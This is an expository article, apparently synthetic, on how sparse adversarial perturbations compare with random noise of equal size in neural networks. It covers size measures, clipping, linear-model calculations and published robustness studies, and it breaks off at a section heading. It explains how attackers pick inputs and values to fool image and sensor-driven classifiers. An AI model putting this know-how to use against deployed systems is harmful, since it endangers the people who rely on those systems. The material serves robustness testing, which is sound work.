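# Sparse adversarial perturbations and random noise of equal size in neural networks

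## Perturbations and what it means for two to be the same size

An adversarial perturbation is a change to a neural network's input, found by search, that makes the network err. It can be very small. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, reports in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that researchers had shown by 2004 that such changes defeat the linear classifiers in spam filters, and that two groups independently found an effective way to compute them for neural networks in 2013. Some adversarial perturbations change every number in the input slightly, while sparse ones change only a few numbers, sometimes just one.

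Random noise of about the same overall size as a sparse adversarial perturbation usually does almost nothing to the same network, because its many small effects mostly cancel. This matters for testing because ordinary tests will probably reveal a network that noise can break. But a network that fails only under a few particular changes can pass every ordinary test and still be easy for an attacker or an unlucky fault to break. Telling these cases apart requires comparing perturbations of equal size. Size can be measured in several ways, and the ratio between the sizes of the same two perturbations can differ by a factor of ten or a hundred depending on the measure.

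### The network, its margin and its gradient

A trained network is a fixed function that takes d numbers as input and returns other numbers. For images, the inputs are pixel intensities on a scale from 0 to 1, with three per pixel if the image is in colour (Carlini and Wagner, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, 2016). A 32 by 32 pixel colour image, the format of the common test set CIFAR-10, therefore has d = 3,072. A classifier returns one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score.

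The *margin* of a correct prediction is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score. If a picture of a cat gets 4.1 for "cat", 2.9 for "dog" and less for everything else, the margin is 1.2. A perturbation makes the network err if it pushes the margin below zero. Some networks have no classes and so no margin. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins* (Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that take 102 numbers about a heat exchanger (the inlet velocity, the inlet temperature and the heat flux at 100 points along the wall) and return the pressure and velocity of the fluid at 3,977 points. An attack on these networks succeeds when it shifts the predicted field by more than a set fraction of the field's size, 30 percent in the main results.

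The *gradient* of the margin is a list of d slopes, one per input. Each slope is the rate at which the margin rises when that input rises and the others stay put. (Training uses gradients too, but with respect to the network's internal weights. Here the weights stay as they are and the inputs move.) If g is the gradient and δ the perturbation, then for small δ

change in margin ≈ g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g_dδ_d

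If the margin has a slope of −3 with respect to an input, raising that input by 0.01 lowers the margin by about 0.03. This linear approximation becomes less accurate as the changes get larger, which is a particular problem for sparse perturbations because they tend to change a few inputs by a large amount.

Random and adversarial perturbations are both lists of numbers δ added to the network's input x. They differ in how δ is chosen. A random δ is drawn from a fixed distribution without using the network's responses, while an adversarial δ comes from a search that uses those responses to find a damaging perturbation. The distinction is blurry, because drawing a thousand random perturbations and keeping the most damaging one is already a crude search. A fair comparison therefore has to state the *search budget*, the number of times each method may evaluate the network. It also needs a *random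 control*, a set of perturbations drawn at random under the same limits as the attack.

NIST classifies attackers by what they know. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, and so can compute the gradient exactly. A black-box attacker can at most submit inputs and see the outputs, which may be full scores or only the winning label. Gray-box attackers fall in between, for example knowing the architecture but not the weights. Carlini and Wagner assume white-box access. They argue that this is realistic because an attacker who can only query a network can train a substitute, attack the substitute and transfer the result to the original. Roy and colleagues assume black-box access because industrial models are often proprietary. Black-box access is weaker but still useful to an attacker, since recent black-box attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to NIST.

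The usual summary of such tests is *robust accuracy*, the share of test inputs that the network still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried. It has no meaning without a limit on the size of the perturbation. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) object to reporting it at only one limit. One network can be more robust to small perturbations while another is more robust to larger ones.

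### Where sparse changes come from

Cameras produce sparse perturbations without an attacker. *Addressing Camera Sensors Faults in Vision-Based Navigation* (2025) describes hot pixels (whose response to light changed after a particle of radiation struck them), pixels stuck fully on or off, and faults in the readout electronics that saturate or disable a whole row or column. *Characterization of the GIGAPYX-4600 CMOS visible image sensor* (2026) reports 37 defective pixels on an entire sensor, fewer than one in a million, and 24 of them respond far too strongly or too weakly to light.

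In an industrial plant, it is natural to count perturbations by instrument. Roy and colleagues consider a single faulty sensor, mis-set valve or corrupted telemetry field, which makes one number out of 102 wrong. For tabular data, the reason for sparsity is the attacker's effort. In *CaFA*, Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues (2025) attack classifiers that, for instance, use ten features of a web page to judge whether it is a phishing site. Each feature the attacker has to alter means more work on the real page.

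NIST describes an attack in which black and white stickers on road signs fooled a sign classifier. A sticker covers a connected patch, so the attacker cannot choose each pixel separately, and the effect has to survive changes of distance, angle and light. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) tested published attacks against commercial sign-recognition systems. Some attacks worked every time against certain functions, but overall success was much lower than the academic results suggested, possibly because commercial systems commonly memorise signs by location.

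### Four measures of size

Researchers measure the size of a perturbation in four ways. L0 is the number of inputs that change. L1 is the sum of the absolute changes. L2 is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. L-infinity is the largest absolute change. A perturbation is *k-sparse* if its L0 size is at most k, and *dense* if it changes all or nearly all inputs. A perturbation's *support* is the set of inputs it changes.

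Suppose ten of the 1,024 pixels in the 32 by 32 colour image each change by 0.5 in all three channels. Thirty numbers change, so L0 is 30, L1 is 30 × 0.5 = 15, L2 is √(30 × 0.25) ≈ 2.74, and L-infinity is 0.5. Random noise can have the same L2 size but change all 3,072 numbers in the image. If each number moves up or down by a, with the sign chosen by a coin toss, the noise has an L2 size of a × √3,072 ≈ 55.4a. This equals 2.74 when a ≈ 0.049.

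| Measure | Ten pixels moved by 0.5 | Dense noise with the same L2 | Noise relative to the ten pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 30 | 3,072 | about 100 times larger |
| L1 | 15 | about 152 | about 10 times larger |
| L2 | about 2.74 | about 2.74 | equal |
| L-infinity | 0.5 | about 0.049 | about 10 times smaller |

Matching the two on L1 gives noise of only 0.0049 per number, slightly more than one of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. Matching on L-infinity gives 0.5 per number, enough to ruin the picture. The L1, L2 and L-infinity noises are each "the same size" as ten altered pixels by their own measure, but the L-infinity noise changes each number about a hundred times as much as the L1 noise. Dense noise cannot match the L0 size. In general, if k of the d inputs change by equal amounts, matching on L2 multiplies the per-input change by √(k/d) and matching on L1 multiplies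 it by k/d, so the matched noise levels differ more when inputs are larger or perturbations are sparser.

The limits in common use do not match one another either. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Mind the Box*, give 12 for L1, 0.5 for L2 and 8/255 (about 0.031) for L-infinity on images of this format. A perturbation that moves all 3,072 numbers by 8/255 stays within the L-infinity limit, but its L2 size is 1.74, more than three times the L2 limit. The ten-pixel perturbation breaks all three limits. Even one pixel moved by 0.5 in its three channels has an L2 size of 0.87, which is over the L2 limit. So a network can do very well under the standard L2 and L-infinity limits without ever having been tested on an image with one heavily altered pixel. Scionis and colleagues make the general point that a network that withstands dense perturbations may be much weaker against sparse ones, and that the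 available benchmarks do not cover the sparse case.

The choice of measure also determines which perturbation is most damaging. Croce and Hein give the best step under each limit for a linear approximation of the network, ignoring the valid range of the inputs. Under an L-infinity limit, the step moves every input by the full amount in its harmful direction. Under an L2 limit, it moves each input in proportion to its slope. Under an L1 limit, it changes only the input with the steepest slope. For the same network and image, the first two steps are therefore dense, while the third is as sparse as possible.

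Unlike L1, L2 and L-infinity, L0 counts the changed coordinates and does not depend on how far they moved. *FocusBranch* (2026), a paper on proving robustness to few-pixel changes, calls it a "pseudonorm" for this reason. Doubling a perturbation doubles its L1, L2 and L-infinity sizes but leaves its L0 size unchanged. Ben-Tov and colleagues criticize both kinds of limit because one on L0 may let a feature change by any amount, while one on L2 or L-infinity may let the attacker change many features. In *CaFA*, they bound the largest change and then reduce the number of changed features.

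The count also depends on the unit. Carlini and Wagner count pixels rather than channels, so their L0 for the ten-pixel example would be 10 instead of the 30 in the table. For video, NIST calls attacks "sparse" if they change a small number of frames, though a single frame may hold a million pixels.

A count of non-zero entries is also sensitive to negligible changes. Changing each of the 3,042 numbers that the ten-pixel perturbation left alone by 0.001 would be invisible and would hardly affect the L2 size, but it would raise L0 from 30 to 3,072. Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, prefer graded measures for this reason. One is the Hoyer measure, a rescaled ratio of L1 to L2, which is 1 when only one input changes and 0 when all inputs change by the same magnitude. The ten-pixel perturbation scores about 0.92,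 the version with the invisible additions about 0.90, and the coin-toss noise 0. L0 is still the natural choice for counting failed sensors.

### Clipping, rescaling and replacing

Even when the measure is specified, the perturbation that reaches the network may be smaller than the experimenter intended. Pixel intensities must stay between 0 and 1, so software clips any value outside that range. If half the numbers in an image are exactly 0 or 1, the coin toss will push half of those out of range, and clipping will cancel the change. A quarter of all the changes then vanish, and the L2 size of the noise drops from 2.74 to 2.37. An attacker who picks the signs can keep every change within range, so the attack keeps its full L2 size. Unless the experimenter corrects for this, clipping biases the comparison in favour of the attack.

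Scaling up the noise to compensate for clipping causes more clipping, so the right scale is not obvious. Experimenters used to approximate it by trial and error. Rauber and Bethge (2020), in *Fast Differentiable Clipping-Aware Normalization and Rescaling*, compute it exactly. Their method sorts the inputs by the scale at which each one reaches the edge of its range. Between consecutive scales in this list, the squared L2 size after clipping grows linearly with the squared scale, so the method adds up the segments until it reaches the target size and calculates the scale at that point. Audio has the same problem, and *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification* (2026) proposes a simple diagnostic, the average relative gap between the L2 size of the noise as drawn and the L2 size of the change that remains after processing.

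Careless clipping can also weaken attacks. Earlier L1 attacks first cut a perturbation down to the L1 limit and then clipped it to the valid range, which could leave it smaller than the limit. Croce and Hein enforced both constraints in one exact step, which improved nearly every attack they tried it on. With their full method, they found that earlier work had overestimated robustness under L1 limits. The valid range also changes which step is best. With an L1 limit of 12, a step cannot put the whole change on one number, because each number can move by at most 1. For an image with random intensities, Croce and Hein calculate that the best step changes on average more than twice as many numbers as the size of the limit, so more than 24 here.

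Rescaling every input by the same factor doesn't affect comparisons of perturbation size, provided everyone knows the scale. Storing intensities from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, for example, multiplies every L1, L2 and L-infinity size by 255. *Foolbox* (2017), a Python library for running attacks, divides by the permitted range to remove the effect of scale. Comparisons can change when different inputs get different factors. Roy and colleagues standardise each input by subtracting its average over the training data and dividing by its standard deviation. One standardised unit is then 0.26 metres per second for the inlet velocity, 17.0 kelvin for the temperature and 6,303 watts per square metre for the heat flux. One-unit shifts in the velocity and in a flux reading have the same L2 size after standardising, but in the raw numbers the flux shift is about 24,000 times the velocity shift.

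Neither version is inherently correct. Dividing by the standard deviation treats ordinary variation as the right basis for comparison, whereas Ben-Tov and colleagues divide by each feature's full range. Ma (2026), in *When Fusion Helps and When It Breaks*, a study of networks that process price charts as images, fixes the limit in raw pixel units and converts it whenever a network expects standardised inputs, so that the permitted set of images stays the same. Only L0 is unaffected by rescaling, because a nonzero change stays nonzero. Rounding, however, can reduce a change to zero. *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (2019) argues for measuring distances between images in whole brightness steps, the units in which image files store brightness. The L1-matched noise from the example, at 1.24 steps per number, would round to 1 and lose about a fifth of its size.

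Some faults and attacks replace a value instead of adding to it, so the size of the perturbation depends on the original value. A dead pixel reads 0 whatever the scene, so the perturbation is large where the scene is bright and zero where it is black. The attack of Roy and colleagues also replaces values. It may overwrite a reading with any value within one standard deviation of the training average, so a reading that starts two standard deviations below the average can move by up to three. At a point on the wall where the heat flux is close to zero, the attack may write in 18,891 watts per square metre, which is an unremarkable value by itself but a very large change.

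Categories are an extreme case. Networks usually receive a category as a row of zeros with a single 1, so switching categories turns one entry off and another on. This change has an L2 size of √2 ≈ 1.41, however similar the two categories are. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) notes that an L2 limit therefore treats a category switch as much larger than a small numerical shift that is equally effective as an attack. In principle, a simple remedy is for the random control to replace values where the attack replaces them and add to values where the attack adds to them, over the same range.

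### Sparse or dense, chosen or random

A perturbation can be sparse or dense, and it can come from a search or a random draw. These two properties are independent, so there are four combinations.

| | Chosen by search | Drawn at random |
|---|---|---|
| **Sparse** | Ten pixels, and their new values, that an attack has picked to lower the margin | Ten pixels picked blindly and given random values; hot or dead pixels on a sensor |
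| **Dense** | Every number moved by up to 8/255 in its harmful direction | Coin-toss or Gaussian noise over the whole image |

The usual demonstration compares the top left of this table, a sparse attack, with the bottom right, dense random noise of equal L2 size. The attack breaks the network and the noise does not. Audiences conclude that the network has a hidden weakness at a few inputs, but the two perturbations differ in both how they are chosen and how many inputs they change, so either difference, or the two together, could explain the damage. Comparing within a row isolates the effect of choice, and comparing within a column isolates the effect of sparsity. Roy and colleagues compare within the top row, using a random control that changes the same number of inputs as the attack, within the same bounds.

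In the top row, the attacker chooses both the support (which pixels to change) and the values to write into them. There are about 3 × 10²³ ways to pick ten pixels out of 1,024, even before choosing the values. To separate the effects of the two choices, an experimenter can keep the support that an attack found and draw the values at random, or draw the support at random and search only over the values. If random values on the attack's support are enough to break the network, then the location matters most, and a fault at those inputs could do the same harm without an attacker.

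Comparing a sparse attack with dense random noise leaves out dense attacks. For a given L2 size, the worst perturbation overall is always at least as damaging as the worst sparse one, because sparse perturbations are among the options. A sparse attack that does more damage than dense noise of equal L2 size is therefore no evidence that sparse perturbations are more dangerous than dense ones, since a dense attack of that size might have done even more.

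## Why random noise of a given size usually does little

In the simplest case, a network's margin is a weighted sum of its inputs, with weights w, plus a constant. The linear approximation is then exact, so a perturbation δ changes the margin by w·δ = w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + w_dδ_d. In a real network, the gradient takes the place of w for small perturbations.

The most damaging perturbation of L2 size e moves each input in proportion to its weight. It lowers the margin by e|w|, where |w| is the Euclidean length of the weight vector w.

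Now let coin tosses choose the signs. Noise of the same L2 size moves every input up or down by a = e/√d. Input i adds either +aw_i or −aw_i to the margin with equal probability, so the average change is zero. The typical change comes from squaring the sum. The squared terms add up to a²|w|². The cross terms, which multiply one input's contribution by another's, average to zero because two independent coin tosses agree as often as they disagree. The mean squared change is therefore a²|w|² = e²|w|²/d, which gives

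typical change from random noise ≈ e|w|/√d

largest possible change = e|w|

The two differ by a factor of √d, which is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image (3,072 numbers) and about 388 for the 224 by 224 colour images (150,528 numbers) usually taken by networks for ImageNet, a large photograph collection. Geometrically, a random direction in a high-dimensional space is almost perpendicular to any direction fixed in advance, including w.

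The cat picture has a margin of 1.2. If |w| = 1, the best-chosen perturbation with the L2 size of the ten-pixel example, 2.74, lowers the margin by 2.74, more than twice the amount needed to make the network err. Random noise of this size typically moves the margin by 0.049. To change the prediction, it would have to move the margin about 24 times as far as usual, in the harmful direction.

The cancellation depends on the inputs changing independently. If every input rises by the same amount a, the margin changes by a times the sum of the weights, which is the full e|w| when all the weights are equal. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, give an example in which each image contains one vertical or one horizontal line, and the images with vertical lines are very slightly brighter overall. A linear classifier that adds up the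 pixels separates the two kinds perfectly. A uniform brightness change with an L2 size of 0.1, which a slight drift in exposure could cause, fools it however large the image is. In an image of 2,500 pixels, independent random noise, such as sensor noise, has to be at least 15 times as large to fool it in even 1 percent of draws.

### Random sparse noise

Suppose the noise changes only k inputs, picked at random, and moves each of them up or down by e/√k, so that its L2 size is still e. Each input has a k/d chance of being among those picked. If picked, it contributes w_i²e²/k to the mean square. Multiplying the two and adding up over all inputs gives

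(k/d) × (e²/k) × |w|² = e²|w|²/d

Random noise of a given L2 size e has the same typical effect, e|w|/√d, whether it changes one input, thirty or all 3,072. The k cancels because when fewer inputs change, each changes by more, and in the mean square the two exactly offset each other.

In a linear model, then, sparsity by itself does not increase the average effect of noise. If a ten-pixel attack does far more damage than dense noise of equal L2 size, the typical gap between them comes from the attack's search. This holds only at equal L2 size. If an experimenter matches the noises on L1 instead, the ten-pixel noise has about ten times the L2 size of the dense noise, and so about ten times the typical effect.

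If a fault in a colour image moves all three channels of a pixel together, as a dead pixel roughly does, their contributions no longer cancel. With equal weights on the channels, the typical effect grows by a factor of √3. Dense noise that moves the channels together gains the same factor, so the comparison stays fair as long as the channels move together in both kinds of noise or independently in both.

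Dense and sparse noise of equal size move the margin by the same amount on average, but their largest effects may differ. Suppose the network puts all its weight on a single input, with |w| = 1 again. Dense coin-toss noise of L2 size 2.74 always moves the margin by 0.049. Noise on 30 random inputs misses the important one in 99 percent of draws and has no effect. In the remaining 1 percent it moves the margin by 0.5. If the margin is 0.3, the dense noise never causes an error, while the sparse noise causes one in about 0.5 percent of draws. This difference disappears when the weights are all equal. Thirty changes of 0.5 then typically shift the margin by 0.049, and by at most 0.27 if every change is harmful. The next section covers how concentrated the weights are.

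*Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs* (Levene and Harris, 2026) provides data for testing the equality on trained networks. Levene and Harris add Gaussian noise to each input with probability p, for p of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. For each p, their fitted curves give the noise level at which the network's squared error, taken as the 95th percentile over draws, reaches twice its normal value. The L2 size of such noise is proportional to the noise level times √p, so if only L2 size matters, this product should be the same for every p.

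The product is nearly constant, between 0.30 and 0.31, for a network that diagnoses breast cancer from 30 measurements of cell nuclei. For a network that reads handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, it falls from 0.23 at p = 0.25 to 0.15 at p = 1. Sparse random noise was therefore, if anything, less harmful to the digit network than dense noise, which did the same harm at about two thirds of the L2 size. The linear model doesn't predict this difference, and large noise probably takes the digit network outside the range where the model applies.

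### How far noise must go to reach the boundary

The *decision boundary* is the set of inputs at which the margin is zero. For a linear model, the L2 distance r from an image to the boundary is the margin divided by |w|, so an adversarial perturbation of length r is just enough to reach it. Random noise in d dimensions moves the image only about 1/√d of the noise's length along w, so it must be roughly √d times as long as r to reach the boundary.

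Fawzi and colleagues proved that for a linear classifier with d inputs, the noise length at which 1 percent of draws change the prediction is between 0.31√d and 1.07√d times the average distance to the boundary. They also trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten fours from fives, using 784-pixel images scaled to an L2 length of 1. On average, an adversarial perturbation needed a length of 0.08 to change the prediction, and random noise needed 0.97 to change it in 1 percent of draws. The ratio is 12, which matches the bell-curve value of √784/2.33. The noise was longer than the average distance from a training image to the nearest image of the other digit, which was 0.72. Two nonlinear classifiers, built from polynomials of degree two and three, had ratios of 11 and 10.

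The following year, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended the result to nonlinear classifiers and to a mixture of chance and search. In their *semi-random* setting, chance picks m directions and the attacker then finds the smallest damaging perturbation that combines them. With m = 1 this is random noise, and with m = d it is an ordinary attack. In between, the required length is about

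√(d/m) × the distance to the boundary

On average, m random directions capture a share m/d of the squared length of the gradient w. An attacker confined to them works with a gradient √(m/d) times as long as the full one, so the perturbation has to be √(d/m) times as long as the unrestricted attack. If m is 1 percent of d, that is only 10 times as long, whereas purely random noise would have to be about 388 times as long for an ImageNet network. A perturbation can therefore still be small when 99 percent of the directions are closed to the attacker.

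For a nonlinear network, the result requires the boundary between two classes to be flat enough. To measure flatness, Fawzi and colleagues consider, at each point of the boundary and on each side, the largest ball that touches the boundary there and stays entirely on that side. R is the radius of the smallest of these balls, and it is infinite for a flat boundary. The theorem requires R to be at least 5 × (d/m) × r, times a constant that is close to 1 when m is in the hundreds but much larger for a single random direction. For m = 0.01d, R must be at least about 500 times the distance to the boundary. The required length can then be about 0.9 to 1.5 times its value for a flat boundary.

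The d/m in this condition comes from the length of the semi-random perturbation, which is √(d/m) × r. Most of that length is parallel to the boundary. Over a distance s in that direction, a surface of radius R departs from a flat one by about s²/2R. At the smallest permitted R, this is about r/10, so the perturbation still meets the boundary roughly where it would meet a flat one. A more strongly curved boundary could bend towards the image, making random noise more dangerous than the formula predicts, or away from it, making the noise safer.

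The team tested the formula on the small network LeNet, using MNIST and CIFAR-10, and on the larger VGG-F and VGG-19, using ImageNet. For each of 1,000 images they searched for the smallest damaging perturbation, first without restriction and then within m random directions. They divided the ratio of the two lengths by √(d/m), so that 1 means perfect agreement. The averages were 1.00 or 1.01 when m was a quarter of d, and between 1.04 and 1.10 when m was a hundredth of d. The agreement is very close, although both lengths come from a search that may miss the true minimum. The team couldn't measure R in so many dimensions, so they drew two-dimensional slices through the boundaries. In these slices the boundaries looked nearly flat except where several classes meet. Such corners don't violate the condition, which concerns only two classes at a time.

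In another demonstration, the permitted directions were copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at random places and sizes. An invisibly faint combination of these words made a network classify the picture as a pineapple. These directions were far from uniformly random, so the formula may also hold for directions with some structure.

A similar argument applies to sparse perturbations when the support is random and the attacker chooses only the values. The k selected inputs hold k/d of |w|² on average, so the best values lower the margin by about e|w|√(k/d). In the cat example, random values on ten random pixels shift the margin by 0.049, the best values on the same pixels lower it by about 0.27, and the best perturbation over the whole image lowers it by 2.74. Optimizing the values alone therefore increases the effect by a factor of √k, here about 5.5. The theorem does not strictly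 cover this case, because selecting random inputs differs from selecting random directions. The result will also vary from draw to draw if a few inputs hold most of the weight.

### Noise of other shapes

Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, ask what happens when both the noise and the attack have a limit other than L2. They draw noise uniformly from all perturbations within a given L1, L2 or L-infinity size, or within one of the measures in between. They then compare the size at which a small fraction of draws changes the prediction with the size of the smallest attack, using the same measure for both. For a linear classifier the ratio is, up to a constant,

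- under L1: d × (largest weight) / |w|
- under L2: √d
- under L-infinity: (sum of the absolute weights) / |w|

If w points in a random direction, the L-infinity ratio is also of order √d, while the L1 ratio is about √(2d ln d). For 3,072 inputs, the L1 ratio is about 222, four times the L2 ratio. Franceschi and colleagues call the L1 noise sparse. Most inputs change slightly and a few change a lot, but the noise is not k-sparse because practically every input changes.

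The ratio of 222 is larger because of the attack, which under an L1 limit puts the whole perturbation on the input with the largest weight. It doesn't show that networks resist sparse noise especially well, since the noise still follows the e|w|/√d rule when its size is measured in L2. For a classifier that uses only one input, the L-infinity ratio is 1, so random noise is about as effective as an attack, but the L1 ratio is d.

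Franceschi and colleagues fitted the one free constant, 0.72, on a linear digit classifier and used it unchanged to predict how VGG-19 would respond to noise on 200 ImageNet pictures. The predictions were close for every measure they tried. Their theory also predicts that networks tolerate coarse rounding of pixel values, which acts like dense L-infinity noise. Most pictures kept their label when their pixel values were rounded to 3 bits.

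In another experiment, closer to sparse noise, they added Gaussian noise only to the nearly white pixels of 30,000 pictures, with the same total variance each time. The fewer white pixels a picture had, the stronger the noise on each. The theory predicts that the noise needed to change the label in 15 percent of draws is between half and twice √d times the distance to the boundary, regardless of how many pixels share it. The results roughly matched this, except in pictures with a lot of white, where changing the label sometimes took more noise than predicted, perhaps because white pixels often belong to the background. So for VGG-19, as in the linear model, concentrating random noise on fewer pixels made little difference.

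### Noise much larger than the attack

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, measured how much noise trained networks withstand. They trained a separate small network for each of the 45 pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, such as aeroplanes and cats. For each image they computed the gradient once, moved along it until the label changed, and recorded the L2 size of that change to the image. They then tried 2,000 random perturbations of up to 1, 2, 5 and 10 times that size, and counted the image as vulnerable to noise if any of them changed the label. They did not clip the noisy images, so the noise kept its full strength.

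Noise of the same size as the attack succeeded against at most 0.26 percent of the attackable test images in any pair of classes. Over nine of the pairs, the median success rate was 0.17 percent at twice the attack's size, 2.6 percent at five times and 41 percent at ten times. On two ImageNet networks, noise succeeded against only 2.5 and 1.4 percent of images at ten times the attack's size, and against almost none at smaller sizes. Even the 41 percent overstates how often a single draw of noise succeeds. On one cat picture that counts as vulnerable at ten times the size, 83 of the 2,000 draws changed the label, and on one aeroplane picture only 4 did.

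To explain this, Sutton and colleagues start from a flat boundary at distance r. They prove that a random perturbation drawn from all those of L2 size up to e crosses it with probability at most

½ × (1 − r²/e²)^(d/2)

The probability falls exponentially with the number of inputs. With 3,072 inputs and noise ten times as long as r, it is about 1 in 10 million. Testing a network with random noise of this length would take millions of samples per image to find a weakness that one gradient calculation reveals.

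Under this bound, 2,000 draws of noise at ten times the attack's size should succeed against fewer than 1 image in 5,000, but they succeeded against 41 percent. The most likely reason is that the attack was crude. It followed a single direction, so its length is only an upper bound on the distance to the boundary, as the paper acknowledges. If the true distance is about 0.6 times the attack's length, a flat boundary gives 2,000 draws an even chance of at least one success. Curvature could also contribute. In either case, noise ten times the attack's size was often rather more than ten times the distance to the boundary, and the networks were closer to failing than the attack indicated.

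Sutton and colleagues explain the weak effect of random noise by both the high dimension of the input and the gap between the data and the boundary. In one of their models, the data of two classes fill two half-balls whose flat faces are parallel. As the number of inputs, d, grows, the chance that noise of a fixed length causes an error goes to zero if there is a fixed gap between the faces, but not if they touch. When they touch, typical points lie within about 1/√d of the boundary, and this distance shrinks at the same rate as the part of the noise that points towards the boundary. With a fixed gap, the noise falls further short as d grows. Even a gap small enough for an attacker to cross easily can therefore make the classifier look safe in random tests.

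### Errors in noise and the nearest error

If noise has a fixed total length, the amount per input shrinks as the number of inputs, d, grows. Real sensor noise usually has a fixed strength per input, so its total length grows with √d. The exponential protection disappears for this kind of noise. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the same geometry in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*.

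Add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every input. The change in a linear margin then has standard deviation σ|w|, and the network errs when that change exceeds the margin, r|w|, in the harmful direction. The error rate μ therefore depends only on r/σ, and the number of inputs drops out. Solved for the distance, this is their half-space formula:

r = −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ)

Here Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, turns an error rate of 1 percent into −2.33. If the boundary is flat and noise with σ = 0.1 causes 1 percent errors, the boundary is about 0.23 away. The noise itself has a length of about 0.1 × √3,072 ≈ 5.5, which is 24 times as far. A low error rate under heavy noise therefore does not show that the network resists much smaller perturbations.

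Ford and colleagues tested the formula on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, including some trained on noisy images and one trained on adversarial examples. For each test image, they found the noise level σ that produces a 1 percent error rate, then used gradients to search for the nearest error. Most images lay close to the predicted line. They conclude that adversarial examples are no closer than the error rate in noise would predict, so explaining them doesn't require anything strange about the decision boundary. In the slices of input space they plotted, an error found by noise and one found by an attack usually belonged to the same connected region.

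Some of their results also depart from the formula. For a picture of a panda, 0.1 percent of noisy copies became "miniature poodle", so the formula puts the poodle boundary at a distance of 0.246. A search aimed at poodles found one at 0.189, fairly close to that estimate. A search free to pick any wrong class found "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024, about a tenth of the poodle estimate. The CIFAR-10 network trained on attacks deviated most from the line, with errors farther away than predicted. An MNIST network trained on attacks resisted small perturbations better but handled noise no better, so training that bends the boundary can reduce one kind of error without reducing the other.

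The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives a bound that holds for a boundary of any shape. If a fraction μ of the noisy copies of an image are errors, with μ below one half, then at least half of all the noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. For a given μ, a flat boundary puts the errors as far away as this bound allows. The theorem applies only to the noisy copies, so using the formula for the clean image still requires assuming that the boundary is flat.

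The two groups disagree less about geometry than their titles suggest. The flat-boundary calculation gives the following error rates:

| Length of the noise, in multiples of the distance to the boundary | Share of draws that err, 3,072 inputs | Share of draws that err, 150,528 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 1 in 70 million | practically none |
| 20 | 0.28% | practically none |
| 50 | 13% | practically none |
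| 100 | 29% | about 1 in 19,000 |
| 200 | 39% | 2.6% |

Sutton and colleagues worked in the range at the top of this table, where random sampling finds almost no errors. In the CIFAR-10 example of Ford and colleagues, 1 percent of draws cause errors, but the noise is 24 times as long as the distance to the boundary. Random noise can therefore reveal a nearby boundary, but only if it is much longer than the attack. In both accounts, noise of the same L2 size as a minimal attack does almost nothing.

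Neither account covers how many inputs an attacker has to change. The 0.23 in the formula is an L2 distance along the gradient, and the perturbation that covers it may be dense or sparse. If all 3,072 weights of a linear network are equal in size, the shortest perturbation changes every input by 0.004, about one brightness step. An attacker limited to 30 inputs has to change each by 0.43, and one limited to fewer than 13 cannot succeed, because no input can change by more than 1. If only one input has a nonzero weight, changing that input by 0.23 is enough. The effect of dense Gaussian noise depends on the weights only through |w|, so both linear networks have the same error rate at every noise level.

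## Why a few chosen inputs can do much more

An attacker who may change 30 of the 3,072 numbers in a small colour image chooses which numbers to change and what values to give them. In a linear model, each choice multiplies the effect on the output by a factor that is easy to calculate. If every perturbation has the same L2 size e, random noise typically changes the output by e|w|/√d, where w is the vector of weights and d is the number of inputs, here 3,072. Taking that effect as 1, the best perturbation that can change every input has an effect of √3,072, or about 55.

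### Choosing the values and choosing the inputs

When 30 randomly chosen inputs were changed, the best values had 5.5 times the effect of typical values chosen by coin toss. This factor is √k for k inputs, regardless of which inputs are chosen or what the weights are.

The best 30 inputs to perturb are those with the largest weights. If they account for a share q of |w|², the best perturbation of them has an effect of about 55√q. If all weights are equal, any 30 inputs account for about 1 percent of |w|², so the effect is 5.5 and the attacker gains nothing by choosing which inputs to perturb. If 30 or fewer inputs account for all of |w|², q is 1 and the sparse attack has as large an effect as the best dense one. If the weights are drawn from a bell curve, the largest 30 account for about 8 percent of |w|², so the effect is about 16.

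| Support of 30 inputs | Coin-toss values | Best values |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn at random | 1 | 5.5 |
| Best support, equal weights | 1 | 5.5 |
| Best support, bell-curve weights | 2.9 | 16 |
| Best support, all weight on 30 inputs or fewer | 10 | 55 |

Choosing the values well helps in every network, and it multiplies the effect by 5.5 in every row. Choosing the right inputs to change multiplies the effect by 1 to 10, and it helps only if the network is more sensitive to some inputs than to others. If only one input changes, choosing its value just means choosing the sign of the change, so any gain in the size of the effect has to come from choosing the input.

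The figures for a random support are averages over many draws. If all the weight is on 30 inputs, about three quarters of random supports include none of them and have no effect.

The cat example has a margin of 1.2, so a 30-input attack of L2 size 2.74 succeeds only if the 30 largest weights account for at least 19 percent of |w|². If the weights follow a bell curve, the attack lowers the margin by 0.79 and fails.

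### The effective perturbation dimension

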